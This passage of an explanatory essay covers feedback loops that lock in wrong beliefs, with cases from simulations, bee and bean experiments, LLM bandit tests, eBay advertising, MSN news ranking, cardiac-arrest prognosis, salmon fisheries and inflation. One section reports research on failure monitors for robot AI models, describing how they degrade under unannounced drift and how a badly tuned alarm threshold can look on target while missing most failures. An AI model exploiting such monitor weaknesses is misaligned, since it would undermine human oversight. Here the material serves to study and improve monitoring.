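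In *Pack Light on the Move*, LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) repeated the simulation and criticised two of its choices. The original runs lasted only 500 periods, too short to show the long-run behaviour. The simulated organisation also gave full weight to results from before a shock, which delays learning, as in the earlier example of constant random testing.

The results with no shocks clearly show incomplete learning. After 500 periods, an almost greedy organisation had tried 89% of the options fewer than 15 times, and that share was the same after 5,000 periods. Its average success rate barely rose, from 74% to 74.5%. With a moderate search setting, the rate rose from 78% to 80.5%.

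LiCalzi and Marchiori then added a rule for discarding old evidence. Each time the organisation chooses an option with at least 30 results, it compares the first half of that option's record with the second half. The larger the difference, the more likely it is to delete the first half. A stronger version of the rule also resets the estimated chance of success to 50% for every option that the organisation hasn't tried since the last deletion, so an option that once seemed poor can be chosen again. Adding this reset improved performance in changing environments by more than LiCalzi and Marchiori had expected.

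In runs of 5,000 periods, the best amount of search fell steadily as shocks became more frequent, with no initial rise among the changing environments. With the stronger rule, it also fell overall in runs of 500 periods. These results qualify the shape of Posen and Levinthal's curve but strengthen their main argument. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, 2025) cites several other works that also found the best level of search can fall as turbulence rises.

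However, the stronger rule would not help the shop. Small orders always earn 10, so the two halves of their record are identical and the shop never resets its estimate for large orders. The rule works in the simulation partly because a single shock can change several options at once. When an untried option changes, there is a 50% chance that the current favourite changes too, which can prompt a reset. In the shop, only the payoff for large orders changes.

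### Failures with a different cause

Some feedback loops keep a wrong estimate in use even though the records contain enough information to correct it. Suppose a police department splits 100 patrols a day between two districts in proportion to the incidents it has recorded in each. A patrol has a 30% chance of finding an incident in either district, but the records start with 60 incidents in the first district and 40 in the second.

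On the first day, 60 patrols find an average of 18 incidents in the first district and 40 find 12 in the second. The totals are now 78 and 52, which is still a 60:40 split, so the department sends the same numbers the next day. It expects 60% of recorded incidents to come from the first district, and 60% do. A monitor that compares the expected and recorded shares would wrongly report success, because the two districts are equally risky.

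The department mistakenly treats the number of recorded incidents as a measure of risk, when it also depends on the number of patrols. Dividing incidents by patrols gives 30% for each district, which would correct the error without any new test. This is not strictly lock-in, because the department still collects results from both districts. Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of feedback loop in a model of patrol allocation.

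Now suppose the chance of finding an incident in the second district rises to 33%. Ignoring random variation, the department would take about seven months just to divide its patrols equally. The second district's share would then keep rising slowly towards 100%, which is far too high for a district only slightly riskier than the first.

### Robot monitors that keep learning

A model can also become outdated simply because nobody updates it. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in monitors that predict when a robot will fail. The robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. During each attempt at a task, the monitor computes a risk score from the model's internal signals and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually train such monitors before deployment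 and don't update them afterward.

Jadhav and colleagues compared a fixed monitor with one that continued to learn. After each attempt, the learning monitor used the outcome to refit only its last layer, the part that turns internal signals into a risk score. It received no notice when conditions changed. The researchers first trained both monitors on 200 simulated attempts under normal conditions, then changed the conditions every 60 attempts, for example by dimming the lights, recolouring objects, moving the camera or wearing down the robot's grip.

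They measured how often a failed attempt had a higher peak risk score than a successful attempt at the same task. A monitor that guessed would score 50%. In the main test, the fixed monitor scored 70.7% and the learning monitor 73.6%. Learning helped in four of the five test sets, with gains of 2 to 5 points, and made no clear difference in the fifth. The evidence from the main test is weak because the 95% confidence interval for the gain just includes zero.

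The gains were larger when the researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms through the monitors. After an unannounced switch to a new task or a new version of the robot's model, the fixed monitor averaged 54% and the learning monitor 66%. Both monitors scored 53% in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor scored 71% and the fixed one 51%.

Learning made the monitor slightly worse when nothing changed. Before the switch, the learning monitor averaged 56% on the real runs, compared with 62% for the fixed monitor. Starting again after a change did not work well either. A monitor designed to detect drift and then retrain scored below the fixed monitor in all the simulated test sets. On the real runs, a monitor that retrained at the exact time of the switch averaged 61%, less than the one that kept learning.

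The method of adjusting the monitor's alarm threshold also affected how many failures it caught. The researchers wanted false alarms on no more than about 10% of successful attempts, so they adjusted the threshold only after successes. In one simulated test set, this gave false alarms on 8% of successes and caught 94% of failures. When they adjusted the threshold after every attempt, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures. The target was then alarms on 10% of all attempts, although at least 17% of attempts failed under every condition. Someone who checked only the overall alarm rate could conclude that this monitor was on target while it missed most failures.

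The fixed monitor's problem is not lock-in proper, because these monitors only watch. The system records the outcome of every attempt, whatever the monitor predicted, and refitting can use those outcomes. A monitor that stopped the robot after each alarm would lose some of this information because, as Jadhav and colleagues point out, stopping an attempt hides its outcome. If the monitor wrongly learned to treat a safe movement as dangerous, it could stop the robot every time, and the system would never record the successes that would correct it.

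## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

People in a laboratory decide for themselves how readily to test an action, whereas in a simulation the programmer decides this for the learner. Most of the experiments described here have fixed payoffs, so they are about incomplete learning. A few change the payoffs partway through, so they are closer to the shop's situation.

### The hot-stove effect

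In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the *hot-stove effect*, in which a bad result stops a learner from trying an option again, so the learner never finds out if that result was unusual. The name refers to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose 100 people choose each week between eating at home, which they value at 5, and a new restaurant. A restaurant meal is worth either 10 or 2, with equal probability, so it averages 6 and is the better choice. Everyone tries it once. After that, people go back only while the average of their own meals there is above 5.

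After the first week, 50 people think the restaurant is worth 10 and 50 think it is worth 2. The average belief is 6, which is correct. In the second week only the first 50 return. About 25 of them have another good meal and still believe 10, while the other 25 have a bad one and lower their estimate to 6. The 50 who stayed at home still believe 2. The average belief across the town is now

(50 × 2 + 25 × 10 + 25 × 6) / 100 = 5

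which is too low, although nobody has made a mistake in arithmetic. Those who began too optimistic have moved from 10 to an average of 8 because they went back. Later runs of bad meals will drive more customers away, and anyone who leaves does so with an estimate of 5 or less. Every estimate that stops changing is therefore too low.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who choose a disliked option less often instead of dropping it. If the disappointed diners went back once a year, they would still correct their mistake, but much more slowly than the satisfied diners would correct theirs.

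Denrell and March offer this process as another explanation of why people and organizations seem to avoid risk and resist change. The usual explanation is that they are cautious by nature. In the example, half the town appears to prefer a safe 5 to a risky 6, but those people may not mind risk at all, since they believe the restaurant is worth 2.

Although the effect is relatively easy to derive in theory, Rich and Gureckis (2015) say in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that the simple version, with one uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to create in the laboratory. The clearer evidence comes from tasks with many similar options, where people easily form a wrong belief about some of them.

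### Good beans left uneaten

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004), 88 students played a computer game about beans. The 36 kinds of bean differed in shape and number of speckles, and eating one either raised or lowered the player's energy by 10. Each kind appeared three times. Players saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. Energy left at the end was worth up to $5.

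The students then sorted beans into good and bad. They got 77% of the bad beans right but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would give 50%. Fazio and colleagues explain that players who mistake a bad bean for a good one eat it, lose energy and learn the truth, while players who mistake a good bean for a bad one avoid it and go on believing it is bad.

The second experiment, with 208 students, tested another possible explanation, that losses hold people's attention more than gains do. Half the students saw what each refused bean would have done. If attention were the cause, they should also have learned more about bad beans than good ones, but the gap disappeared. It remained large among the students who saw results only for beans they accepted. The two groups learned about equally well overall, so the missing feedback mainly changed which mistakes people made.

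Another experiment varied the incentive to try a bean. When good beans added 10 points and bad ones subtracted 2, players accepted 73% of the beans. When good beans added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10, they accepted 63%, and the gap in learning was larger.

In the most direct test, 75 students read a note before playing, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. The note either recommended these beans or warned against them, and its advice could be true or false. Students who read false praise ate the beans, lost energy, and by the fourth such bean were avoiding them as often as students who had read an accurate warning. Students who read a false warning mostly avoided the beans through all 15 appearances, and many still called them bad at the end. Those who tried them usually learned that the beans were good. In an earlier version with milder advice,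 only about half the students followed the note at first, and only those students showed the effect.

Missing results explained only part of the pessimism. Students also judged beans they had never seen in the game, and they tended to call these bad even when the beans were equally similar to known good and known bad ones. Full feedback did not remove this tendency. People may therefore undervalue an untried option from the start, before avoidance can preserve the error.

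### Learning traps

A *learning trap* is a stable false belief that survives a lot of experience. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied one that arises when people base a decision on too few features. Their players were beekeepers, who could harvest honey from a bee's hive or avoid it. The bees differed in four features, such as the number of legs and the type of wings, and two of these features determined the payoff. For one player, the payoffs might be

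| | Single wings | Double wings |
|---|---|---|
| Two legs | −3 | +1 |
| Six legs | +1 | +1 |

There are 16 different bees, four in each cell. A player who avoids only the two-legged bees with single wings earns 12 points from a full set. One who avoids all two-legged bees earns 8, and one who harvests from every bee earns 0. The rule of avoiding all two-legged bees is easy to learn from a few early stings. All the points it misses come from two-legged bees with double wings, and because the player never approaches them, nothing the player sees afterwards contradicts the rule.

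According to Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, fewer than 25% of players in this experiment learned the full rule when they saw results only for the bees they approached, and more settled on a rule that used a single feature. When players also saw what the avoided bees would have paid, most learned the full rule. Li and colleagues repeated the task with 215 adults and got a similar pattern. With the original payoffs and choice-dependent feedback, 39% still followed a one-feature rule in the final test. *The role of attentional processes*, which reports two eye-tracking experiments with 324 people, also found that many players fell into the trap.

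In earlier work, Rich and Gureckis simulated the task with ALCOVE, a computer model of how people learn categories. They found that an error lasted only when the learner both gradually stopped attending to features that seemed unimportant and received results only for the bees it approached. A learner that received the same number of results, but for randomly chosen bees, did not get stuck, so the amount of data mattered less than which bees it came from.

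They then tested 101 people. Those who saw results only for their own harvests made the correct choice 71.5% of the time in the final test, compared with 81.5% for those who saw all results. The restricted group approached more bees in the first quarter of the game, which suggests that people will take some risk to get information. The two groups' average earnings did not differ reliably, partly because a few players with full information kept approaching nearly every bee and got stung.

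*Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes three changes that Rich and Gureckis tried in 2018, hoping to keep players' attention broad. They made individual bees more distinctive, added randomness to the payoffs, and hid some of the features. None of these changes reduced the number of trapped players or helped more people learn the full rule.

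Two other changes did help. In one, researchers regularly showed players how their earnings compared with the best possible earnings, and fewer players got trapped. This requires somebody to know what a better policy would earn, a figure that the shop's monitors lacked.

The other change made losses common by reversing the payoffs, so that the four bees in one cell gave 3 points and the other twelve took away 1. In the final test, the odds of a player using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as with the original payoffs. Li and colleagues attribute this to losses making people pay more attention.

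The task's layout suggests another reason. With reversed payoffs, a player who relies on legs alone might approach all the two-legged bees and get stung by half of them. Following this overly optimistic rule produces evidence against it, whereas following the overly pessimistic rule in the original task does not. The hot-stove effect alone would therefore predict that fewer people get stuck with the reversed payoffs, even if players paid no extra attention to losses.

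In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned its true structure better. Exploring can lose points in such a task, so players who learn more don't necessarily score higher.

### When the payoffs change

Navarro, Newell and Schulze (2016), in *Learning and choosing in an uncertain world*, compared how people explore when payoffs stay fixed and when they change during the game. Lee and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people explore more when instructions lead them to expect a change.

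More exploration in general doesn't guarantee a test of the action that matters. To examine this, Lee and colleagues had 214 adults play a simpler version of the bee game. Half of them saw results only for the bees they approached. After 64 bees, the dangerous combination changed without warning, for example from two legs with single wings to two legs with double wings. The players then met another 96 bees.

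What a player could notice depended on the rule they were already using. The table shows three rules, using legs and wings as the example. The points are per block of 16 bees, for a player who keeps the same rule. The last two columns show how many players later said they had noticed a change. The final column comes from a second experiment, in which 102 new players read beforehand that the bees' behaviour might change once.

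| Rule before the change | Points before | Points after | Noticed, no warning | Noticed, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid only two-legged bees with single wings | 12 | −4 | 69% | 94% |
| Avoid all bees with single wings | 8 | −8 | 67% | 77% |
| Avoid all two-legged bees | 8 | 8 | None | One player |

Players with either of the first two rules started getting stung by bees that had been safe. Those avoiding all two-legged bees saw no difference, because both the newly dangerous bees and the newly safe ones had two legs. Of the 21 unwarned players in this position, 19 were still using a one-feature rule at the end. This is lock-in in human learners, because their records contained no sign of the change even though approaching two-legged bees with single wings, which they had been right to avoid, was now worthwhile.

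The experiment shows that people can fail to notice a hidden change, but the change did not lower these players' earnings. They had been missing one group of friendly bees and now missed another, so they lost 4 points a block both before and after. In the shop, by contrast, the loss grows as demand rises.

The warning made players slower to settle on the full rule before the change. Among those who had learned that rule anyway, it multiplied the odds of learning the new one by about 14, though this estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about 3 to 70). The warning made almost no difference to players who were avoiding all two-legged bees. With it, 93% of them kept a one-feature rule to the end, compared with 90% without it.

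Part of the reason may be that players would have learned little from a test. A player who looks only at legs treats all two-legged bees as one group. Approaching half of that group gains 1 and approaching the other half loses 3, so the average result is a loss of 1, both before and after the change. A player who took the warning seriously and tried a few two-legged bees would probably have been stung by some and gone back to avoiding them. To benefit from the test, the player would also have had to notice the wings. This resembles the airline's problem, where one departure from the model did little good because the model left out customers who switch fares. Lee and colleagues suggest that players learn to ignore features that seem irrelevant, which would fit this explanation.

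Most unwarned players who had been avoiding all bees with single wings noticed a change and gave up that rule after the stings began, but most of them never found the new one.

People can also miss information that is freely available. *Young Kids Avoid One Learning Trap That Often Snares Adults*, from Neuroscience News, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which adults quickly learned to look only at the objects they needed, while four- and five-year-olds kept looking around the screen. When the task unexpectedly changed, the children noticed important things that the adults had stopped looking at. The adults could have found the answer by looking, without making different choices, so this case is only partly like the shop's.

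### From a game to an organization

These experiments give strong evidence that people make extra mistakes about good beans and friendly bees because they don't see the results of the actions they avoid. The experimenters chose at random who would see those results, so differences between the people don't explain the extra mistakes. The experiments give much weaker evidence about how common lock-in is outside the laboratory. The designers built games in which a simple rule works fairly well and keeps players from finding a better one, and nobody knows how many real decisions have that structure.

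The stakes are also tiny. In the changing bee game a point was worth a penny, so a player who stayed trapped for all ten blocks earned about 40p less than one who used the right rule throughout. More money might make people test more, because they would have more to gain, or test less, if a bad result would hurt. The bean experiments suggest that the balance of gains and losses matters, because players tried fewer beans when the loss from a bad bean was larger than the gain from a good one.

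Another limit is that the players had only 96 bees in which to discover the change. Some of those who failed might have succeeded with a thousand. A business may run the same policy for years, and unlike a lone player, it can watch its competitors, listen to customers and hire people who disagree with the current plan. But a manager may need permission to run a test and may be blamed if it goes badly. Some of these differences make a firm more likely than a player to discover a change, and others make it less likely, so the share of players who were trapped (19 of 21) can't be used to estimate the share of firms that would be.

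### Language models

Researchers give language models similar tests by describing the available actions and past results in text and asking for the next choice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often choose greedily and explore too little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) says this problem persisted in most models, although the strongest ones, such as GPT-4, had done better with some prompt wordings. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to how often current models get stuck.

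Training can improve a language model's average score without stopping it from giving up on actions too early. *When Greedy Wins* compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples, with reinforcement learning. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for making the same choices as the UCB algorithm, which adds a bonus to actions with few results. The trained models often scored higher than UCB itself, but some did so by following a variant of its rule that could stop trying an action too early, after a few disappointing results. This is the hot-stove effect, which UCB is designed to prevent.

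A higher average can hide such failures. Take the two coins from the earlier example, where A lands heads 80% of the time and B 50%. Suppose one learner settles on A in 90 runs out of 100 and gets stuck on B in the other 10. Its long-run average is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

heads per toss. A second learner always finds the better coin but spends a fifth of its tosses on B for ever, and averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The first learner scores higher even though it fails permanently in a tenth of its runs. For this reason, *When Greedy Wins* also uses the *suffix failure rate*, which is the share of runs in which the learner never chooses the best action after a given round. The first learner's rate is 10% and the second's is essentially zero.

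Even a low suffix failure rate in a fixed world is weak evidence that a learner would detect hidden drift. If B's chance of heads later rose to 95%, the first learner's 90 successful runs would miss the change, and its 10 failed runs would be using the better coin only by luck. The second learner would still be tossing B often enough to notice the rise.

A test with changing payoffs is therefore more informative. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) uses two standard psychology tasks to compare people, language models and bandit algorithms. The first has two actions with fixed average payoffs and lasts only ten rounds. The second has four actions whose average payoffs drift randomly and independently. As in the shop, the results of one action provide no information about whether another has improved.

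But the favourite action's payoff drifts as well, so a learner may find the improved action only because the favourite got worse, as could happen in Posen and Levinthal's simulations. To isolate lock-in, an experimenter would hold the favourite's payoff steady, raise the payoff of a neglected action, and count the runs in which the model chooses the neglected action again.

Language models can also help another algorithm adapt. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) says that a change in the environment can quickly make a fixed exploration strategy unsuitable, and that classical methods handle delayed effects, sudden shifts and text feedback poorly. It describes a policy by De Curtò and colleagues that uses a language model to adjust the choice of action as the context changes. At the shop, such a system might learn from customers'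 emails that they want more than the shelf holds, before anyone places a large order.

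## Records and field tests of systems in use

A locked-in system keeps no record of what it missed, so the useful field cases are those where someone later varied the policy. These cases are most convincing when the actions were assigned at random. A company can switch an action off in randomly chosen places, or keep a *holdout*, a random group to which it never applies the policy. Without either, researchers have to compare countries that act differently, or one system before and after a change, and something other than the policy may explain the difference.

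### eBay's advertisements

eBay used to pay search engines to show its advertisements next to their results. Its model was that these advertisements brought in sales, and the ordinary data seemed to agree, because people who clicked on them often went on to buy. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested the model by switching advertisements off.

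In a test on some search engines, eBay stopped buying advertisements on searches that included its own name. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links on the same page. For example, 1,000 people might type "eBay shoes", click the advertisement and buy 200 pairs. If 995 of them would otherwise have clicked the free link and bought at the same rate, the advertisement accounts for only one of those sales, but a monitor that counts sales after advertisement clicks would record all 200.

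In another experiment, eBay switched off its other search advertisements in randomly chosen parts of the United States and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The estimated return on spending had been more than 1,600% in an analysis of ordinary data with the usual statistical controls. In the experiment it was about −63%, a loss of 63 cents per dollar spent. The margin of error was wide but excluded breaking even. Blake and colleagues explain that people search for things they already intend to buy, so clicks and purchases rise together whether or not the advertisement has any effect. The advertisements did lead new and infrequent customers to buy more, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who would have bought anyway.

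More data of the same kind would not have exposed the error, because it would still have lacked results for people who saw no advertisement. The model was probably wrong from the start, since it could credit advertisements with purchases people already intended to make, whether or not the market changed. But drift may have contributed. If advertisements work on people who don't know eBay well, they may have paid for themselves when there were more such people. An experiment at one date can't show whether they did. The experiment also measured short-term sales for one very famous company, so its result may not apply to a little-known shop.

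### A news page that kept some choices random

Because news changes quickly, a model that ranks it can soon go out of date. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chose which stories to put at the top of the MSN home page. Its model used a reader's location, age and past clicks to predict which article the reader would open. In a two-week test on one part of the page, the system raised the click rate by more than 25% over the editors' ordering.

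Using three days of MSN records, the researchers trained a policy on the first day's records only. On each later day, they compared it with a policy trained on that day's records. The old policy's click rate was 73% of the newer policy's on the second day, and on the third day it was 46%.

They could make this comparison without running the old policy because the live system made a third of its choices at random. Suppose the editors have supplied 20 articles. The system shows its favourite with probability 0.67 and otherwise draws one of the 20 at random, so each of the other 19 has a probability of 0.33 / 20, or 1.65%. To score the old policy on the third day's records, an analyst keeps only the visits on which the system showed the article the old policy would have picked. She then divides each click by the recorded probability of that choice, the same correction as for the shop's two branches.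 A click on the system's favourite therefore counts as about 1.5 clicks, and a click on any other article as about 61.

The same log can be used to score policies that nobody had thought of when the system collected it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, testing a billion policies this way takes about as much data as 21 ordinary side-by-side comparisons of two policies. The editors' ordering involved no random choices, so it left no such log.

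This is strong evidence of drift, since new stories arrive all the time and breaking news changes what readers want. It doesn't show that MSN's system was locked in, because the live system kept learning. The experiment also didn't include a version that retrained without random choices, so it couldn't measure how much lock-in would have hurt performance. The researchers judged the fresh policy on the same day it learned from, which gave it an advantage. That advantage may have been small, because when they replayed a full day, a newly trained policy overtook the editors after 65,000 visits, or about a minute of traffic.

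The two percentages don't show whether MSN would have noticed the decay from the old policy's own click rate. If the old policy earned clicks on 4% of visits every day, and a fresh one would have earned 4%, then 5.5%, then 8.7%, the ratios would match the reported ones, but MSN would have seen no drop in the old policy's rate. The ratios could also match if that rate had collapsed.

Random choices help only if they are logged correctly. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and a faulty log then records the editors' story with the probability of the system's choice. The researchers simulated this error in 10% of the training records. The policy's estimated performance was three times as high as its performance on correct records, even though the system was exploring properly.

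Another Microsoft application in the same paper shows how improving a policy can cut off the data needed to test alternatives. When a machine in Microsoft's cloud stopped responding, the existing policy was to wait ten minutes before moving its work elsewhere. If a machine recovered after four minutes, the researchers could tell that a three-minute limit would have been too short and a five-minute limit long enough. They could therefore use the old policy's data to evaluate every shorter wait, and they estimated that a better rule would cut wasted time by 19%. But a rule that moves the work after two minutes provides no data on which machines would have recovered at four. Once the new rule is running, Microsoft needs occasional longer waits to keep checking it.

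### Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest

Many people whose hearts restart after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. Doctors estimate their chance of recovery from reflexes, recordings of brain activity, scans and blood tests. When the outlook seems very poor, doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support. Withdrawal is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, where it happens to 40% to 80% of patients who survive the arrest in a coma, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*. Doctors can't randomly assign patients to stay on life support to test a prediction, so the evidence comes from places where practice differs.

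Withdrawing treatment after predicting a poor outcome makes the prediction hard to check. Suppose 100 patients have a sign that doctors read as hopeless, and ten of them would recover with longer treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, the records show 100 deaths. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* reports a similar pattern in practice. Doctors withdrew treatment from 69 patients after predicting a poor outcome, and 68 of them died in hospital. That number would be about the same whether the predictions were excellent or unreliable.

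Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, measured how much uncertainty these deaths leave about how many patients could have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died after withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another arrest when doctors may already have been limiting treatment. The share of patients able to recover was therefore between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have. Neither extreme is believable, but the outcomes alone don't narrow the range.

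The researchers therefore asked 38 specialists to review the uncertain cases, with three or four reviewing each case. Every reviewer put the chance of recovery with continued treatment below 1% in 518 cases and at 1% or more in 227. The reviewers disagreed in the remaining 686. They all put the chance at 10% or more in only 18 cases.

These estimates show that specialists often doubt that death was as certain as the records suggest, but not how many patients would have lived. When the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, the reviewers did recognise them. But Elmer and colleagues point out that the reviewers had learned in hospitals where withdrawal prevents doctors from seeing who would have recovered, and that they knew the patients with uncertain prospects had died. A family may also reasonably choose withdrawal when some chance of recovery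 remains, so an estimated 1% chance doesn't make the decision wrong.

Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a Korean registry in which doctors withdrew treatment from only 12 of 1,373 patients. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at eight German hospitals who had no life-sustaining treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. Both studies tested standard warning signs and counted a prediction as wrong when a patient with the sign recovered well.

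| | Korean registry | German hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients unconscious after about three days | 660 | 101 |
| Good outcome | 108 (16%), at six months | 33 (33%), at twelve months |
| Recovered patients with one particular warning sign | 9% had general brain swelling on an early scan | 17% had no eye reflexes in the first week |
| Recovered patients with two or more warning signs | None | One in the first week, none by day 14 |

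The pessimistic model was therefore right about patients with two or more signs, the minimum European guidelines already required before doctors call a poor outcome likely. The Korean figure is the more reliable of the two, although zero errors among 108 recovered patients is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.4%.

The model was much less informative about everyone else. The Korean rule identified about 58% of the patients who did badly, or roughly 320 people. That left about 340 with no clear prediction, and 108 of them, nearly a third, recovered well. If doctors withdrew treatment from this group because of a single sign, some of those who died would be people who could have recovered, and the records would show every one of those predictions as correct.

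The German study is more open to objection because its researchers excluded 39 patients whose treatment was withdrawn early. If all 39 would have done badly, the share recovering falls from 33% to 24%. Goetze and colleagues found that these patients had test results at least as bad as those of patients who did badly under continued treatment, which is evidence against widespread premature withdrawal in those hospitals. However, they inferred what would have happened to the 39 from patients with similar test results. Korean doctors may also have treated some patients less intensively because they expected those patients to die, a problem that Elmer and colleagues raise about studies from countries where withdrawal is rare.

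Lock-in seems most likely to do harm through the timing of withdrawal. At the American centre, half of the withdrawals of life support for expected brain damage took place within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37. A quarter of the patients who recovered there woke after more than 91 hours. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* (2026) identified a group of late wakers who made up about 13% of its patients and a third of the good outcomes. For the first 48 hours, doctors could not tell them apart from patients with permanent damage by clinical examination. A hospital that usually withdrew support on the second day would see very few such recoveries, so its doctors would have little reason to wait longer.

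Some errors in predicting who will wake after a cardiac arrest may be due to drift. Many hospitals now cool patients after an arrest and sedate them during cooling. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (2026) found that 9.4% of its patients woke late, and attributes this partly to sedatives that clear slowly from a cooled body. A rule of thumb learned before cooling became common could have been accurate then and too pessimistic afterwards. Other errors, such as relying on one sign, may predate cooling. None of these studies separates errors caused by drift from older ones.

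### Salmon that nobody allowed to spawn

In a fishery, one test can take four years. Most sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River return from the sea at age four, spawn and die. Managers decide how many to let past the boats. For decades they based this decision on a curve that related the number of spawners to the number of adults returning later. They kept the number of spawners within a fairly narrow range, so the records contained little evidence about the effects of much larger numbers.

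Suppose managers leave a million spawners each time and four million adults come back, so the fleet catches three million. Two curves fit this record. On the first, extra fish mostly crowd one another out, so two million spawners would produce only 4.5 million adults. On the second, the river has plenty of room, and two million would produce seven million. A manager who believes the first curve keeps leaving a million spawners, and each return of four million matches the forecast. Leaving two million once would show which curve is right. The fleet would catch a million fewer fish that year, and four years later it could catch half a million more than usual if the first curve is right, or three million more if the second is.

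*Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (Walters and Hilborn, 1976) sets out methods for weighing the catch given up in an experiment against the value of the information gained. Walters and Hilborn applied these methods to Fraser sockeye and concluded that an experimental increase in spawning would be worthwhile. *Experimental Harvest Policies for a Mixed-Stock Fishery* (Collie, Peterman and Walters, 1990) addresses a harder practical case, in which boats catch several stocks at once. Sparing one stock for a test then also means giving up fish from others that need no protection.

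From the late 1980s, Canada let more fish through to spawn, under a plan to rebuild the runs. Returns were large in the early 1990s, then fell. Managers forecast more than ten million sockeye for 2009, but about 1.5 million came back. In 2010 nearly thirty million returned. Some people in the industry blamed the poor years on too many spawners, which would mean that the old, cautious curve had been right. In a 2004 report, *Does Over-Escapement Cause Salmon Stock Collapse?*, Walters, LeBlond and Riddell found no evidence that large spawning runs had caused stocks to collapse. Peterman and Dorner later found that sockeye had become less productive along much of the Pacific coast, including in rivers outside the Fraser plan. A shared cause, perhaps in the ocean, fits that pattern better than crowding in one river.

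Managers raised the number of spawners while the ocean was also changing, and they had no comparable Fraser stocks randomly chosen to stay at the old level. The original model may have been wrong about the river's capacity from the start, but the policy change couldn't clearly show whether it was. Comparing results over time gives much weaker evidence than eBay's switch-off, which compared two sets of regions over the same weeks.

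### American inflation

Inflation policy is the hardest of these cases to judge because the evidence is one country's history, with no comparison group. Consumer prices in the United States rose by about 1% a year in the early 1960s and by more than 14% at the peak in 1980. Sargent (1999), in *The Conquest of American Inflation*, considers whether a mistaken belief about unemployment sustained the rise in inflation. Many economists in the 1960s thought a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

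A simplified version of his model shows how policy could protect this belief. Suppose the truth is

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

so that only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment. The public has come to expect inflation of 5%, and actual inflation varies a little around that figure for accidental reasons. In the government's records, unemployment is then 5% when inflation is 5%, 4% when it is 6%, and 6% when it is 4%. A straight line fits perfectly:

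unemployment = 10 − inflation

If the government wants to minimize the sum of the squares of the inflation and unemployment rates, its best choice according to this line is 5% inflation, which is also what the public expects. This state is self-confirming. The government thinks that ending inflation would double unemployment, but in the long run it would not raise unemployment at all.

| Policy | Unemployment the government forecasts | Actual unemployment |
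|---|---|---|
| Inflation stays at 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Inflation drops to zero, and the public still expects 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Inflation stays at zero, and the public expects zero | 10% | 5% |

The middle row shows why this trap is worse than the shop's. A single large order would have corrected the shop's estimate, but a brief cut in inflation would produce the bad result the government feared. The government has to keep inflation down until expectations change, and until then the evidence seems to support the old model.

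After 1979 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised interest rates sharply and kept policy tight. Unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, but by the end of the decade it was back near 5% and inflation was far below its peak. This is roughly what the last two rows would predict. Sargent gives two accounts of how policy changed. In one, policymakers accepted a better economic theory. In the other, they kept re-estimating the old relation with more weight on recent years, until a run of chance events weakened the apparent trade-off. The government then cut inflation a little, which produced data against the trade-off and led to further cuts.

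There are several other explanations, and the simplest involves no false belief. Suppose the government knows the true equation but can't make the public believe a promise of low inflation. While people expect 5% inflation, unemployment this year will still be 10 minus inflation, so the well-informed government chooses 5%, just as the misinformed one does. Better data wouldn't solve this credibility problem, which Kydland and Prescott described in 1977. The usual remedy is a central bank whose promises people trust.

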